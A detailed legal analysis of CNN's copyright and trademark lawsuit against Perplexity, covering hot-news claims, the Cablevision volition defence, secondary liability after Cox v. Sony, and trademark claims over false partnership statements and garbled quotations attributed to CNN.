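Facts have one narrow protection outside copyright. In *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918), the Supreme Court ruled against a news agency that was taking a rival's fresh reports and selling them as its own. New York still recognizes this kind of claim, called "hot news" misappropriation, if the facts are valuable because they are new, the defendant is free-riding on the plaintiff's work, and the practice threatens the existence of the plaintiff's product.

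The New York Times and the Daily News plaintiffs tried such claims against OpenAI and Microsoft, and Stein dismissed them in the April 2025 ruling (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). Stein explained that free-riding means presenting the news as though the defendant had gathered it. The publishers' prompts had given their articles' titles or quoted from them, and most of the answers to the prompts with titles also named the article.

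CNN has not brought a hot-news claim. Its chemical-tank example would support one better than the Times's examples did, because the story was only days old and the prompt did not mention CNN. But Perplexity displays its sources, and a service that credits CNN for a report is not passing it off as its own. So CNN's copyright counts have to rest on its prose, pictures and arrangement of facts, not on having had the story first.

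### Which allegations the slogan answers

Dwyer's sentence is a good answer to the broadest part of Count II, which objects to summaries that only restate the news. A judge could do as Stein did and reject that part without ruling on verbatim copies. CNN has made this easier, because none of its seven examples is a pure summary that a court could compare with the original and find infringing.

Perplexity can't defend the examples themselves by saying "you can't copyright facts", so it needs other defences for them. Close paraphrases fall between reporting facts and copying prose, and neither side can win on them with a general statement about facts, because somebody will have to compare the texts.

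Goodyear says the key question is whether Perplexity is copying "whole paragraphs verbatim", paraphrasing, or merely taking facts. The experts in Law360's *News Orgs Need To Show AI Uses More Than Just Facts* (July 2026) take a similar view of the news industry's lawsuits over AI training. They think publishers must show either that chatbots use their prose or that AI training dilutes the market for human-made journalism. The second argument concerns fair use and would not make a factual summary an infringing copy.

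Both comments apply better to CNN's claims about Perplexity's answers than to Count I. "You can't copyright facts" doesn't justify storing a copy of an article's full text. Perplexity can argue that it copies the prose only to get the facts, but it then has to justify the copying as fair use. The slogan is an even weaker defense against CNN's trademark claims, which concern the network's name and, in part, statements that CNN never made.

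## Perplexity's motion of August 2026 on copying in answers

In its motion of 21 August 2026, Perplexity asks Judge Loretta Preska to dismiss the output claims (Counts II and III) and the trademark claims (Counts IV and V), but not Count I, which concerns the copies in its search index.

Perplexity argues that its users make any copies that appear in its answers, and that it is not legally responsible for what those users do. It adds that CNN has described infringing answers for only seven works.

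Perplexity had made these arguments in earlier cases. It first blamed its users in November 2025, in a motion arguing that Britannica and Merriam-Webster's claim rested on "atypical usage", according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Asks Judge to Ax User Infringement Claim in AI Suit* (2025). In February 2026, in a motion against The New York Times and the Chicago Tribune, it blamed what it called "highly atypical, litigation-driven" behaviour, as Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Seeks to Trim NYT, Chicago Tribune Copyright Suits* (2026) reports. The newspapers amended their complaints instead of answering, so Perplexity filed a new motion in April with a longer version of the arguments it now uses against CNN.

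Most AI companies accused of infringement have relied on fair use. Perplexity chose a different strategy, which Garhart (2026) describes in *Is Perplexity's 'no volition' copyright strategy a clever legal shield* as perhaps both clever and a long shot.

### Who pressed the record button

Perplexity relies mainly on *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), a Second Circuit decision that lawyers call *Cablevision* after the cable company that won the case. An ordinary digital video recorder stores programmes on a disk in the viewer's home. Cablevision planned to keep the disks on its own premises and let customers operate them by remote control. When a customer chose a programme and pressed record, the system would store a copy for that customer to play back later. The owners of the programmes sued Cablevision for direct infringement.

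Someone who tapes a film on a home video recorder makes the copy, not the recorder's manufacturer. The Second Circuit thought the same was true when the machine was in Cablevision's building. It contrasted asking an employee for a copy with "issuing a command directly to a system, which automatically obeys commands". The court found that the customer made the copies, even though Cablevision had built and housed the system and decided which channels it carried.

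The court declined to decide whether a company could be directly liable for a copy someone else made if it contributed enough to making it. The programme owners had claimed only direct infringement, so the court also did not have to decide whether Cablevision was responsible for its customers' recordings.

Perplexity compares the user's prompt to the record button, because its software runs automatically once the user enters a prompt and would produce no answer or copy without one. It also cites *Lopez v. Bonanza.com* (2019), in which Preska herself held that "mere ownership" of a website where users displayed copyrighted images was not volitional conduct, and called the "initiation of the act of copying" the pivotal factor.

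The comparison fits some of CNN's examples fairly well. One person asked the Agent API to analyse CNN's article on the Epstein files and to keep trying until it got the text. That person chose a particular work, much as a viewer chooses a programme. The person was presumably acting for CNN, and Perplexity calls such prompts "goading".

### The question about the chemical tank

Perplexity tells Preska that CNN "repeatedly admits" that none of its protected material appears "without a user prompt requesting that material". It also says CNN does not contend that the answer engine returns infringing content in response to "more generic prompts". Neither statement fits CNN's example of a story about an overheating tank in California. CNN alleges that the chatbot repeated parts of that story "without being prompted with the article title or instructed to provide CNN content". Perplexity counts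 this example among the seven works but never discusses the prompt.

The prompt about Marco Rubio also let Perplexity choose the source, but it asked about his "dropping one of his job titles", which is almost CNN's headline. The tank example is therefore the better test. CNN describes the tank prompt in the text of the complaint but doesn't quote it there, and a detailed enough question can point to a story without naming it. But Preska has to draw reasonable inferences in CNN's favour at this stage.

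In its April brief, Perplexity summarised *Cablevision* as holding that users engage in volitional conduct "when selecting copyrighted content for copying". Unlike a viewer who chooses a cartoon to record, someone who asks Perplexity why 50,000 people have had to leave their homes has not selected any article and may not know that CNN published one.

Under Perplexity's argument, the customer who asked the question "made" the copy. Direct infringement requires neither knowledge nor intent, so a customer who wanted only the news could be an infringer, while the company whose software found CNN's sentences and put them in the answer would not be. A judge may well hesitate to read *Cablevision* that way.

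Perplexity replies that it makes no difference who selects the sources. Cablevision had "unfettered discretion in selecting the programming" it offered for recording, and still won. But Cablevision chose only the channels. It did not decide what each channel broadcast, and its customers chose which programmes to record. The Second Circuit noted that Cablevision had more control over its video-on-demand service, for which it selected the programmes itself. Perplexity's software selects individual articles and then, according to the company's chief executive, the relevant paragraphs in each.

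Justice Antonin Scalia made a similar distinction in his dissent in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014). He reasoned that a copy shop is not a direct infringer because its customers choose what to copy. A video-on-demand service responds to its customers just as automatically, but he thought it could be directly liable because it chooses the content. An answer engine falls somewhere between the two, since its users choose the subject and its software chooses the articles. Scalia's dissent does not bind Preska, but Perplexity could not easily dismiss it as hostile to the volitional-conduct rule, because he thought the rule should have decided the case.

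### Replaying a programme and writing an answer

Cablevision's recorder played back the programme that the customer had recorded, whereas Perplexity's product writes a new text and the user contributes only the question. The difference matters for Count II, which CNN bases on the right to adapt a work. Infringing that right requires preparing an adaptation, and it is odd to say that a user prepared a summary that an LLM wrote.

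CNN's copyright claims therefore have different weaknesses for different kinds of answer. A verbatim copy is easy to recognise as copying, but it resembles a recording, so Perplexity can more easily use *Cablevision* to argue that the user made it. A close paraphrase is harder to prove infringing because it may contain mostly facts, but Perplexity would find it harder to argue that the user made it.

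Perplexity's product also differs from a video recorder in that it does not obey every command, as the free version's response to the request for CNN's Epstein article showed. CNN can argue that when the product accepts some requests and rejects others, it is following Perplexity's decisions about what to copy. Perplexity could respond that such decisions are part of the design. Another New York decision it cites, *White v. DistroKid* (2025), holds that "mere ownership, construction, or supervision" of an automated system does not make a company a direct infringer.

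A 2016 Second Circuit case about MP3tunes may be more useful to CNN. MP3tunes stored people's music online, and its software fetched album covers to go with the songs. The court upheld a jury's finding that MP3tunes itself had infringed the copyright in the covers. In April, Perplexity said this was because the system had retrieved the covers "without a specific user request". The same arguably happened with the chemical tank, where the user asked for information and the software added CNN's prose. In its August motion, Perplexity repeats the principle but no longer cites the case.

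#### One process or two

Perplexity's opponents object to considering the answers in isolation. Britannica and Merriam-Webster complained in November 2025 that Perplexity wanted to present its technology in "discrete, piecemeal parts" to shift liability to its users, according to MLex's *Britannica, Webster defend US copyright claims against Perplexity* (2025). The New York Times and the Chicago Tribune similarly argued in a joint brief on 15 May 2026 that Perplexity itself "scraped, crawled, copied, and curated" their content to generate answers, according to MLex's *Chicago Tribune, New York Times defend copyright claims against Perplexity AI* (2026).

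If CNN is right about the index, this case differs from *Cablevision* because Perplexity copied the articles without a licence before anyone entered a prompt. The cable company had a licence to transmit the programmes, and its system made no lasting copy until a customer asked for one.

However, Count I already covers that copying. Preska could reasonably say that Perplexity's liability for building the index belongs under that count, and that Count II needs a separate act. In its April brief, Perplexity described the newspapers' input claims as based on its alleged "own—i.e., volitional—acts". Perplexity's crawlers are as automatic as its answers, so it can't mean that automation by itself rules out liability. Its position makes more sense as a rule about who starts the process, with the company starting the crawler and the user starting the answer.

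That rule could eventually reduce Count I as well, because a user's question also starts the process when Perplexity-User fetches a CNN page during a search. Perplexity could say the same about the passages its software adds to a prompt. It might also cite *Cablevision*'s separate holding that data passing through a buffer for at most 1.2 seconds was not a copy, although text in an LLM's prompt may last considerably longer. Perplexity makes neither argument in its motion against CNN.

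A recent ruling in the Reddit case suggests that a judge may not see the user as the only actor. In the summer of 2026, a Manhattan federal judge largely declined to dismiss that suit, as Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal* reports. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the court found it plausible that Perplexity had directly circumvented access controls, because it set the parameters and "conduct[ed] the actual queries itself". The ruling concerns the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's ban on circumvention, not infringement, so it does not decide who makes the copy in an answer. Perplexity does not mention the ruling in the motion it filed against CNN a few weeks later.

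The rulings that let publishers' claims over AI outputs proceed do not settle the question either. Sookman (2025), in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*, notes that Judge Sidney Stein accepted in December 2025 that AI-generated outputs can support a viable claim. But Perplexity says nobody had raised the volition argument before him. Preska may therefore be among the first judges to decide whether *Cablevision* applies to an answer that an LLM writes.

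On the allegations alone, CNN has the stronger argument about the tank example, and probably about any answer for which Perplexity chose the article. Perplexity's case is much stronger where the user asked for a particular CNN story. Preska would not have to distinguish between these two kinds of answers now. If one example plausibly shows volitional conduct, she could let Count II proceed and decide about the others once there is evidence of how the software selected its sources.

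### Seven works out of more than 17,000

Even if Preska rejects the volition argument, Perplexity asks her to narrow Count II by dismissing the output claims for all but seven of CNN's works. It argues that CNN alleges no facts about infringing answers for more than 99.9% of its works.

A plaintiff must show infringement separately for each work, and courts reject long lists of works without supporting facts. Perplexity cites *Cole v. John Wiley & Sons* (2012), in which a Manhattan judge refused to let a plaintiff rely on "overly-inclusive lists of copyrighted works". It also cites *Epidemic Sound v. Meta* (July 2026), in which a California court found that general allegations about uploads were not enough to support claims over 1,000 works.

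Perplexity also objects that CNN has not identified which parts of its journalism are protected. The objection is weak for the seven examples, because CNN prints the texts side by side and marks the matching words. It is stronger for the other works, because the judge has no Perplexity answer to compare with the article.

CNN responds that the missing answers are in Perplexity's "sole possession, custody, and control". This argument has some support in *Arista Records v. Doe 3* (2010), where the Second Circuit held that a plaintiff may plead facts "upon information and belief" when the defendant alone has them, or when other facts make the belief plausible. Perplexity's motion also cites the decision, but for its description of contributory infringement.

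In many of the cases Perplexity relies on, the plaintiff could examine both works. Perplexity's April brief cites the complaint in *Larball v. Lipa* (2023), a suit over a Dua Lipa song, as sufficient because the plaintiffs compared sheet music for each work. Anyone can listen to a published song, but CNN cannot see the answers Perplexity gives its users in private. CNN could run thousands of prompts itself, but Perplexity would presumably call those contrived too.

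Still, CNN has to give Preska a reason to believe that the hidden answers infringe, and seven examples are weak evidence of whether users have received text from the other articles. Perplexity says that evidence would "ultimately" contradict any claim that the prompts are typical. It may be right, but that evidence is in its own logs, and Preska cannot weigh it on a motion to dismiss.

#### The same dispute with the newspapers

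Perplexity made this argument against the Times and the Tribune too. Bloomberg Law reported that the two newspapers had alleged no facts to support 3,234 of 3,240 works and had given 11 examples of infringing answers. In the April brief, however, Perplexity applies the figure of 3,234 only to the Tribune, and counts copyright registrations rather than works, out of a total of 3,245. That total does not quite fit a footnote in the same brief, which lists six exceptions. For the Times, Perplexity says the newspaper has supported its claim for five works out of "millions".

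| Publisher | Works with specific examples | What the publisher asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago Tribune | 6 | 3,245 registrations, by Perplexity's count |
| The New York Times | 5 | "Millions" of works |
| CNN | 7 | More than 17,000 works under nine registrations |

The percentages are not comparable, because a single registration can cover thousands of works. But all three cases raise the same legal problem, and Preska is hearing all of them. If she accepts that five examples make it plausible that Perplexity has infringed millions of Times articles, she would find it hard to reject CNN's much smaller inference. If she limits the newspapers to their examples, she will probably limit CNN to its own.

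In April, Perplexity also objected that several of the newspapers' other examples were not registered. It has not raised that objection to CNN's tank article.

Limiting Count II to seven works would probably affect the evidence CNN can obtain more than the money it can recover, because Count I would still cover every work. Perplexity would have a stronger reason to refuse a broad search of the answers it gave users. CNN might then have to show that it needs those answers for other purposes, such as proving that they replace visits to its website.

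### What *Cox v. Sony* changed

If users make the copies, CNN has to rely on Count III, which would hold Perplexity responsible for the users' copying. The Supreme Court made that count harder to win when it decided *Cox v. Sony* in March 2026, two months before CNN sued.

Cox is an internet provider whose customers had illegally shared music. Sony and other record companies had sent it notices about repeat infringers, and a jury awarded the companies $1 billion. According to Perplexity's account of the record, Cox knew of specific customers who kept infringing and loosened its rules for dealing with them, and its employees wrote messages that could be read as contempt for copyright law. The Supreme Court still found that Cox was not contributorily liable.

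The Court held that a provider is liable for its users' infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". A plaintiff can show that intent in two ways:

- inducement, which means actively encouraging users to infringe
- providing a service tailored to infringement, which means one with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use

Before *Cox*, courts in New York could also hold a company liable if it knew about an infringement and materially contributed to it. Stein relied on that theory in April 2025 when he let contributory claims against OpenAI and Microsoft proceed. The theory is no longer available, so his ruling helps CNN much less than it would have a year earlier.

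CNN pleads only inducement, but traces of the old theory remain in its allegation that Perplexity "has the means to prevent such material contribution" and avoids taking sufficient steps to do so. After *Cox*, a failure to prevent infringement is not enough for contributory liability. The free version's refusal to provide the Epstein article therefore no longer gives much support to the contributory claim, though it could help CNN show control for its vicarious claim.

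Secondary liability also requires that someone else has infringed. Perplexity argued in April that the newspapers had identified no users other than themselves, and cited *McGucken v. Newsweek* (2020), in which a Manhattan judge dismissed secondary claims because the complaint described no third-party infringers. Perplexity does not develop this argument against CNN, but CNN's examples appear to have the same weakness. If CNN's own representatives entered the prompts, Perplexity can argue that a copyright owner does not infringe its own copyright by asking for a copy.

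### "Skip the links" and the paid interfaces

The best-known inducement case is *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), about file-sharing software. After courts had acted against Napster, a service famous for pirated music, one defendant advertised itself as "the best Napster alternative", a fairly clear appeal to people who wanted free music.

The slogan "Skip the links" is much less clear. Perplexity used it to promise "a single, comprehensive answer that summarizes everything you need to know". Perplexity says the slogan only tells users that they don't need to read through many pages themselves. The Times and the Tribune say it expressly encourages users to get news from answers "based on copies" of their articles, according to MLex.

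Both readings may be right, which is a problem for the publishers. The slogan encourages people not to visit the publishers' websites, which may hurt them. But a reader can skip a link and receive a summary that contains only facts, which is not infringement. The slogan also does not encourage anyone to request an article's text. By CNN's account, Perplexity seems to have removed the slogan from its promotional material, and the latest use that CNN dates was in August 2024, well before the answers in CNN's examples.

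Perplexity supports its argument with *Hikma v. Amarin* (2026), a Supreme Court patent decision. The Court said that encouragement must be affirmative and clear to its audience, and that vague language plus speculation about how people may react is not enough. Patent and copyright law differ, but *Grokster* borrowed the inducement rule from patent law, so Preska may find the comparison persuasive.

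The instruction for developers on extracting more content through the Search API is better evidence for CNN. It comes closer to encouraging copying because it helps customers obtain more of a page's text. Perplexity discusses the slogan and its advertisement for "deeper sourcing", but not this instruction. But it isn't an instruction to extract articles without permission, and plenty of text on the web is free to use.

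Emails that promote Perplexity as a way to gather news have the same limitation, because a judge would have to infer that the company meant its users to receive copied prose. Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025) reports that Judge Colleen McMahon let secondary claims proceed against Cohere in November 2025. But she ruled before *Cox*. In its April brief, Perplexity "respectfully disagrees" with her decision if it means that advertising an AI product for news is enough to support such claims.

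Perplexity adds that, unlike Cohere, it has a programme for paying publishers. The publishers suing Cohere had pointed to Perplexity's deals as a contrast. Those deals are some evidence against a plan to profit from infringement, but they do not cover CNN's articles, and Perplexity may pay some publishers while hoping to use others' work for free.

CNN would struggle even more to show that Perplexity offers a service tailored to infringement. Perplexity's April brief gives examples of people using the answer engine to ask about the number of bedrooms in the White House or the surviving paintings by Vermeer. Software developers can also use the Search API and the Agent API to search government documents, company websites and licensed material. That would count against CNN if it tried to treat either API as a separate service because the two supplied most of its long copies. On the present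 complaint, the contributory claim is the weakest of CNN's copyright claims.

### Profiting from infringement

Vicarious liability does not depend on intent, so *Cox* leaves it in place. In its motion, Perplexity challenges only the claim that it has a direct financial interest in its users' infringement. It does not dispute that it can supervise those users, which would have been awkward to deny because it runs every stage of the system.

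A financial interest can be direct if the company's revenue is tied to infringing sales, or if the chance to infringe attracts customers. Perplexity says CNN has shown neither. Perplexity's subscribers pay the same whether or not their answers contain copied text. In *White v. DistroKid* (2024), a Manhattan judge found such monthly payments insufficient for that reason. The federal appeals court in *Cox* took the same view of monthly fees for internet access in 2024, and the Supreme Court declined to review that part of its decision.

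The argument is sound for flat subscriptions, including the Pro plan that CNN used for the Rubio example, but less convincing for the APIs. A Search API customer pays for each request, so Perplexity earns money from the same transaction in which it delivers CNN's text. The payment is only half a cent, but its size doesn't determine whether the benefit is direct.

Perplexity answers that the price depends on the number and complexity of requests, not on whether the results contain copyrighted material. *Shapiro, Bernstein v. H.L. Green* (2d Cir. 1963) suggests that charging the same price for lawful and unlawful material is not a complete defence. In that case, a chain of stores let another company run its record departments in exchange for a percentage of the sales, and some of the records were bootlegs. The Second Circuit held the chain vicariously liable even though it earned the same percentage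 on legitimate records. Perplexity can still argue that a fee for search results differs from a share of record sales.

CNN's theory about what attracts customers is weaker. CNN alleges that good, up-to-date news leads people to pay for Perplexity. Perplexity's simpler explanation is that people want their research done quickly. To succeed, CNN needs to connect subscriptions to the copying itself, not just to news. The Comet example could help, because a browser assistant that supplies subscriber-only articles would attract people who don't want to pay for them. But CNN doesn't allege that anyone subscribed to Perplexity for that reason.

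The vicarious claim therefore has a better chance than the contributory one, especially for the APIs. If both fail and Preska accepts the volition argument, only the users would be liable for copying in the answers. *Cablevision* matters more after *Cox*, because when the Second Circuit decided it, the court could treat contributory liability as the natural way to deal with a company that supplied the means of copying. CNN can argue that the court never meant to leave copyright owners without either a direct or a contributory claim. Perplexity can reply that the Supreme Court knowingly narrowed secondary liability, and that only Congress should widen it again.

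### Where the motion stands

Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit* reported Perplexity's motion in August 2026. As of early December, the motion was the latest publicly known step in the case, with no known opposition from CNN, reply from Perplexity or ruling by Preska. CNN has probably responded by now, since the court's rules normally allow 14 days to oppose a motion, but judges often agree to a longer schedule.

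The older motions were also awaiting a decision when last reported. Britannica's case is before Judge Jennifer Rochon, and Law360's *Encyclopaedia Britannica, Inc. et al v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025) listed no ruling by June 2026. Law360 also listed no ruling in the Times case by then. Judge Katherine Polk Failla's 2025 ruling in the Dow Jones suit did not address who makes the copies in an answer.

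| Case | Judge | Perplexity's motion on answers | Publishers' opposition | Known ruling on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones and New York Post | Failla | None known | None known | None |
| Britannica and Merriam-Webster | Rochon | 3 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | None |
| The New York Times and Chicago Tribune | Preska | 27 February 2026, replaced 17 April 2026 | 15 May 2026 | None |
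| CNN | Preska | 21 August 2026 | None known | None |

Preska could decide the newspapers' cases first and apply her reasoning to CNN's, or rule on all the cases together. Rochon might rule before her, but neither judge's decision would bind the other. Only the Second Circuit or the Supreme Court could settle the volition question for both, and a party usually cannot appeal a refusal to dismiss until the case is over.

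A defendant normally has to admit or deny each allegation in a formal answer, but most courts postpone that duty for the whole complaint when a motion challenges only part of it. Perplexity can therefore leave Count I out of its motion and still put off saying whether its index contains CNN's articles.

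## The trademark claims and Perplexity's reply

Counts IV and V concern the use of CNN's name, so they can cover text that CNN never wrote. If an AI system invents a quotation and credits it to CNN, CNN has no copyright claim because the system copied none of its prose. A ruling that Perplexity's copying is fair use would not defeat the trademark claims, because under the Lanham Act those claims depend on whether a use of the name misleads people or harms a famous mark.

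CNN accuses Perplexity of telling users that CNN belonged to Comet Plus when it did not, showing altered versions of CNN's stories under the CNN name, and attributing nonsense to CNN. Perplexity asks Judge Preska to dismiss all of these claims.

### The Comet Plus answer

When a user asked Perplexity's chatbot "What is Comet Plus?", it replied that subscribers "get a premium news bundle similar in spirit to Apple News Plus". It named CNN first among several outlets "participating as launch partners". The complaint, written six months after CNN and Perplexity ended their term sheet, gives no date for the answer but describes it in the present tense.

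Perplexity argues that the answer was accurate. CNN had been a launch partner, it says, "which is all the answer engine stated".

The verbs in the answer are in the present tense. Subscribers "get" the bundle, and CNN is "participating" in it. Someone who asks what a subscription is wants to know what it includes now, and would naturally conclude from this answer that it includes CNN. The phrase "launch partner" can describe a company that has since left, but Perplexity's argument would suit an answer that Comet Plus had launched with CNN.

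CNN may never have participated as a launch partner. Perplexity tells Preska that CNN "admits" it did, but the paragraph Perplexity cites describes only a negotiated term sheet and Perplexity's publicity for it. CNN says the term sheet "would have allowed" Perplexity to offer CNN's paywalled articles to subscribers.

CNN also overstates its case when it calls the answer "fabricated". Perplexity had announced CNN as a partner, and news reports from October 2025 repeated the announcement. Software that retrieved one of those reports could give an outdated answer without inventing anything. If that happened, it would help Perplexity show good faith, which courts consider, but a company can infringe a trademark without intending to.

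The legal test is whether "an appreciable number of ordinarily prudent purchasers" would probably be misled. Perplexity points out that CNN cites only one answer. However, the question that prompted it was an obvious one for a potential customer to ask, and Perplexity lists it elsewhere in its motion among the legitimate uses of its product. The answer also described something Perplexity sells, which makes it resemble advertising. In its April brief against The New York Times, Perplexity (2026) objected that the newspaper had no example of Perplexity using the newspaper's trademarks to promote Perplexity's own products, but CNN does have such an example.

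On these allegations, CNN has the better argument about false affiliation. But the claim may not be worth much money, because CNN does not allege that anyone bought Comet Plus expecting to read CNN.

### CNN's name as a citation

CNN next objects to Perplexity omitting or changing parts of a story without saying so and then showing the result beside CNN's name. Perplexity describes this theory more broadly, as an objection to answers that "accurately depict" CNN's content and name CNN as the source. Perplexity's defence, nominative fair use, works much better for accurate citations than for altered stories.

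Courts in New York normally judge confusion by eight factors, including the strength of the trademark, any evidence of actual confusion and the defendant's good or bad faith. In a 2016 case about a computer security qualification, the Second Circuit added three more for a defendant that uses a trademark to name its owner's product:

- whether the defendant needs the trademark to describe the product
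- whether it uses only as much of the trademark as it needs
- whether it does anything to suggest that the owner sponsors or endorses it

All three favour Perplexity when a citation is accurate. Its software cannot credit a CNN article without naming CNN. Perplexity says the name appears only as a small "cnn" link after a fact, and few readers would mistake such a link for an endorsement. Even if the answer copies too much of the article, the link correctly identifies the text's source. In *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), the Second Circuit similarly allowed eBay to use Tiffany's name to describe genuine Tiffany jewellery.

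Accurate citations have also hurt Perplexity. The attorney James Rubinowitz told Bloomberg Law that the company probably "shot itself in the foot" with them, because they make it easy for publishers to trace the source of an answer. The citations help a publisher prove copying but weaken its trademark claim. Leaving out the publisher's name would not create a trademark claim either. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), the Supreme Court refused to let plaintiffs use the Lanham Act to demand credit for copied material.

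Perplexity's use of CNN's name is harder to defend when its answer alters the story. Suppose CNN reports that a senator denied taking a bribe, and Perplexity's answer attributes the accusation to CNN but omits the denial. Perplexity still needs CNN's name to cite the report. But the Second Circuit's test for endorsement includes whether the defendant's language accurately reflects the relationship between the two products, and this answer misrepresents what CNN reported.

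CNN could also cite *Gilliam v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1976). ABC had cut 24 minutes from 90 minutes of Monty Python programmes, and the comedians objected to ABC broadcasting the edited version as their work. The Second Circuit thought they would probably succeed under the Lanham Act. Perplexity does not mention the case in its motion.

However, every summary leaves something out, and users expect that. CNN needs an example of a misleading omission, but it describes none in the text of its complaint. In April, Perplexity criticised the Times for the same gap, noting that the newspaper alleged such omissions happened "often" without showing any. This part of CNN's case therefore has little factual support, although its legal theory is reasonable.

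### The Arteta quotations

In CNN's example of garbled text, Perplexity's chatbot was asked for quotations attributed to Mikel Arteta, manager of the English football club Arsenal, and produced lines such as "I burn every of blood this football to make it better." When asked why the quotations looked wrong, it suggested bad transcription, bad machine translation or a copy-editing problem.

CNN says the chatbot blamed CNN. Perplexity says it defended CNN, because it told the user that the quotations appeared "garbled or mistranscribed" and advised against concluding that CNN was mocking Arteta or was incompetent. Both are partly right. The chatbot was polite about CNN, but transcription, translation and copy-editing are jobs a news organisation does, so its explanation pointed towards CNN. Perplexity's lawyers now call the episode "a technical malfunction", which sounds more like a fault in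 Perplexity's own system.

The chatbot also gave its warning only after someone questioned the quotations, so a user who had copied one and left before then would not have seen it.

CNN does not identify the article in the text of its complaint or say what Arteta actually said. If CNN itself published the garbled sentence, then Perplexity quoted it correctly and the example would not support CNN's claim. CNN can easily resolve this by producing the article.

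#### Blurring and tarnishment

CNN argues that errors like this dilute its trademark. *Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2025), a December 2025 ruling on a suit against OpenAI, requires a plaintiff to show that its trademark is famous and that the defendant used it in commerce after it became famous, in a way likely to dilute it. Perplexity does not dispute that CNN's name is famous.

Blurring happens when association with a similar trademark makes a famous one less distinctive. The usual examples are imaginary products such as Buick aspirin. If enough unrelated companies sold things called Buick, the name would bring cars to mind less readily. Perplexity is right that using "CNN" to refer to CNN does not blur the trademark.

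Tarnishment fits CNN's complaint better. It occurs when the association harms the famous trademark's reputation, and a news organisation that seems to publish gibberish looks careless. CNN only has to show that such harm is likely.

Perplexity replies that a single glitch is unlikely to cause such harm. It argues that no reasonable user would think CNN was reporting that Arteta had said these things, especially after the chatbot's warning. This argument is persuasive for the quotation CNN chose, because the sentence is too strange to deceive many people. A fluent invented quotation could do more damage because readers would have no reason to question it, but CNN does not offer one.

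*Tiffany* is another obstacle for CNN. The Second Circuit rejected the jeweller's dilution claim because eBay had used the name only for Tiffany's own goods, so there was no second product to blur or tarnish the name. CNN can answer that a quotation it never published is a second product, made by Perplexity and carrying CNN's name. That argument again depends on whether the quoted words were in the original article.

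### How often AI assistants distort news

The BBC's *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants* (2025) suggests that such errors were common. The BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news, told them to use BBC sources where possible, and had its journalists check the answers. Of the quotations that the assistants attributed to BBC articles, 13% were altered or did not appear in the article cited. Of the answers that cited the BBC, 19% introduced factual errors.

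The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from the same four assistants. They found a significant problem in 45% of answers and a serious sourcing problem, such as a missing or incorrect attribution, in 31%. Perplexity did best, with significant problems in 30% of its answers, compared with 76% for Gemini.

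The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested attribution more directly in March 2025. Its researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave eight AI search tools an excerpt from each article, and asked them to identify the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity's free version was wrong 37% of the time, again the best result.

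These figures suggest that misattributed news is not a rare malfunction. However, they do not measure how often Perplexity misquotes CNN, and the products have changed since the studies. The studies also count many faults that would not violate trademark law, such as missing context or a broken link. CNN does not cite any of the studies in its complaint, and Preska would normally consider only what the complaint alleges.

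Harm to a publisher's reputation is harder to measure than the errors. BBC audience research published alongside the October study found that people blamed news providers as well as AI companies for mistakes in AI summaries, even for mistakes the assistant had introduced. This finding supports CNN's tarnishment theory better than the complaint's unsupported claim of "serious damage".

### What judges have ruled so far

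CNN's best authority is Judge McMahon's November 2025 ruling in the Cohere case. The publishers in that case sued for trademark infringement and false designation of origin. They alleged that when a user asked for an article with retrieval turned off, Cohere's Command model sometimes invented the whole text and presented it under the publisher's name. Cohere replied that it needed the publishers' names to credit their articles.

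McMahon rejected this defence, because nominative fair use does not let a company put somebody else's name on its own product. Mondaq's *Cited and Indicted* quotes her calling such false attribution "precisely the type of conduct the Lanham Act seeks to prevent", and suggests the decision may be the first to find that misattributed AI fabrications can violate the act.

McMahon's reasoning would cover the Arteta quotations if Perplexity's software garbled them, though a few garbled sentences are less serious than an invented article. In its April brief, Perplexity tried to distinguish the ruling by saying that Cohere had displayed the publishers' trademarks in a free trial meant to attract paying customers, whereas the Times had no example of Perplexity using the newspaper's trademarks in advertising. The distinction is not very convincing, since Perplexity also offers a free version alongside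 its paid plans. Perplexity's August motion against CNN does not mention McMahon's ruling.

Judge Stein has twice let dilution claims against OpenAI proceed, but neither ruling settles whether AI errors dilute a trademark. Loeb & Loeb's *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025) reports that in April 2025 he allowed newspapers' claims against OpenAI and Microsoft to go forward. In December he considered seven trademarks owned by the publisher Ziff Davis and let only the Mashable claim proceed. He held that the complaint at most suggested that the other six brands, including CNET and PCMag, were well known, and did not adequately allege that the trademarks themselves were famous.

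No judge is known to have ruled on the substance of a trademark claim against Perplexity. Dow Jones and the New York Post brought similar trademark claims in 2024, but Judge Failla's 2025 decision concerned where they could sue. The claims by Britannica and the Times are still pending.

The New York Times's trademark claims against Perplexity, which Preska is also hearing, are the closest comparison to CNN's. The Times accuses Perplexity of displaying invented content and undisclosed omissions beside its "famous, registered trademarks", and CNN's complaint largely repeats that language. The Times's two examples are a product recommendation falsely credited to its review site Wirecutter and invented content credited to its sports publication The Athletic. Perplexity objects that neither example uses the Times's own name, and that Wirecutter and The Athletic are not household names. Neither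 objection applies to CNN's claims, though CNN gives only one example of invented text.

### What CNN could gain

A trademark victory would not require Perplexity to pay for news that it reports and credits accurately. Its main value to CNN would be an injunction against false claims of partnership and false attributions. This injunction would also be easier to get than one for copyright infringement, because since 2020 federal law has presumed irreparable harm once a trademark owner proves a violation, though the defendant can rebut that presumption.

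CNN is less certain to recover money. It asks for statutory damages on its trademark counts, but the Lanham Act reserves these mainly for counterfeit marks, and CNN does not allege counterfeiting. It could recover money for dilution only by proving that Perplexity acted wilfully. For infringement, it could still seek compensation for its losses as well as Perplexity's profits, but it would have to connect both to particular false statements.

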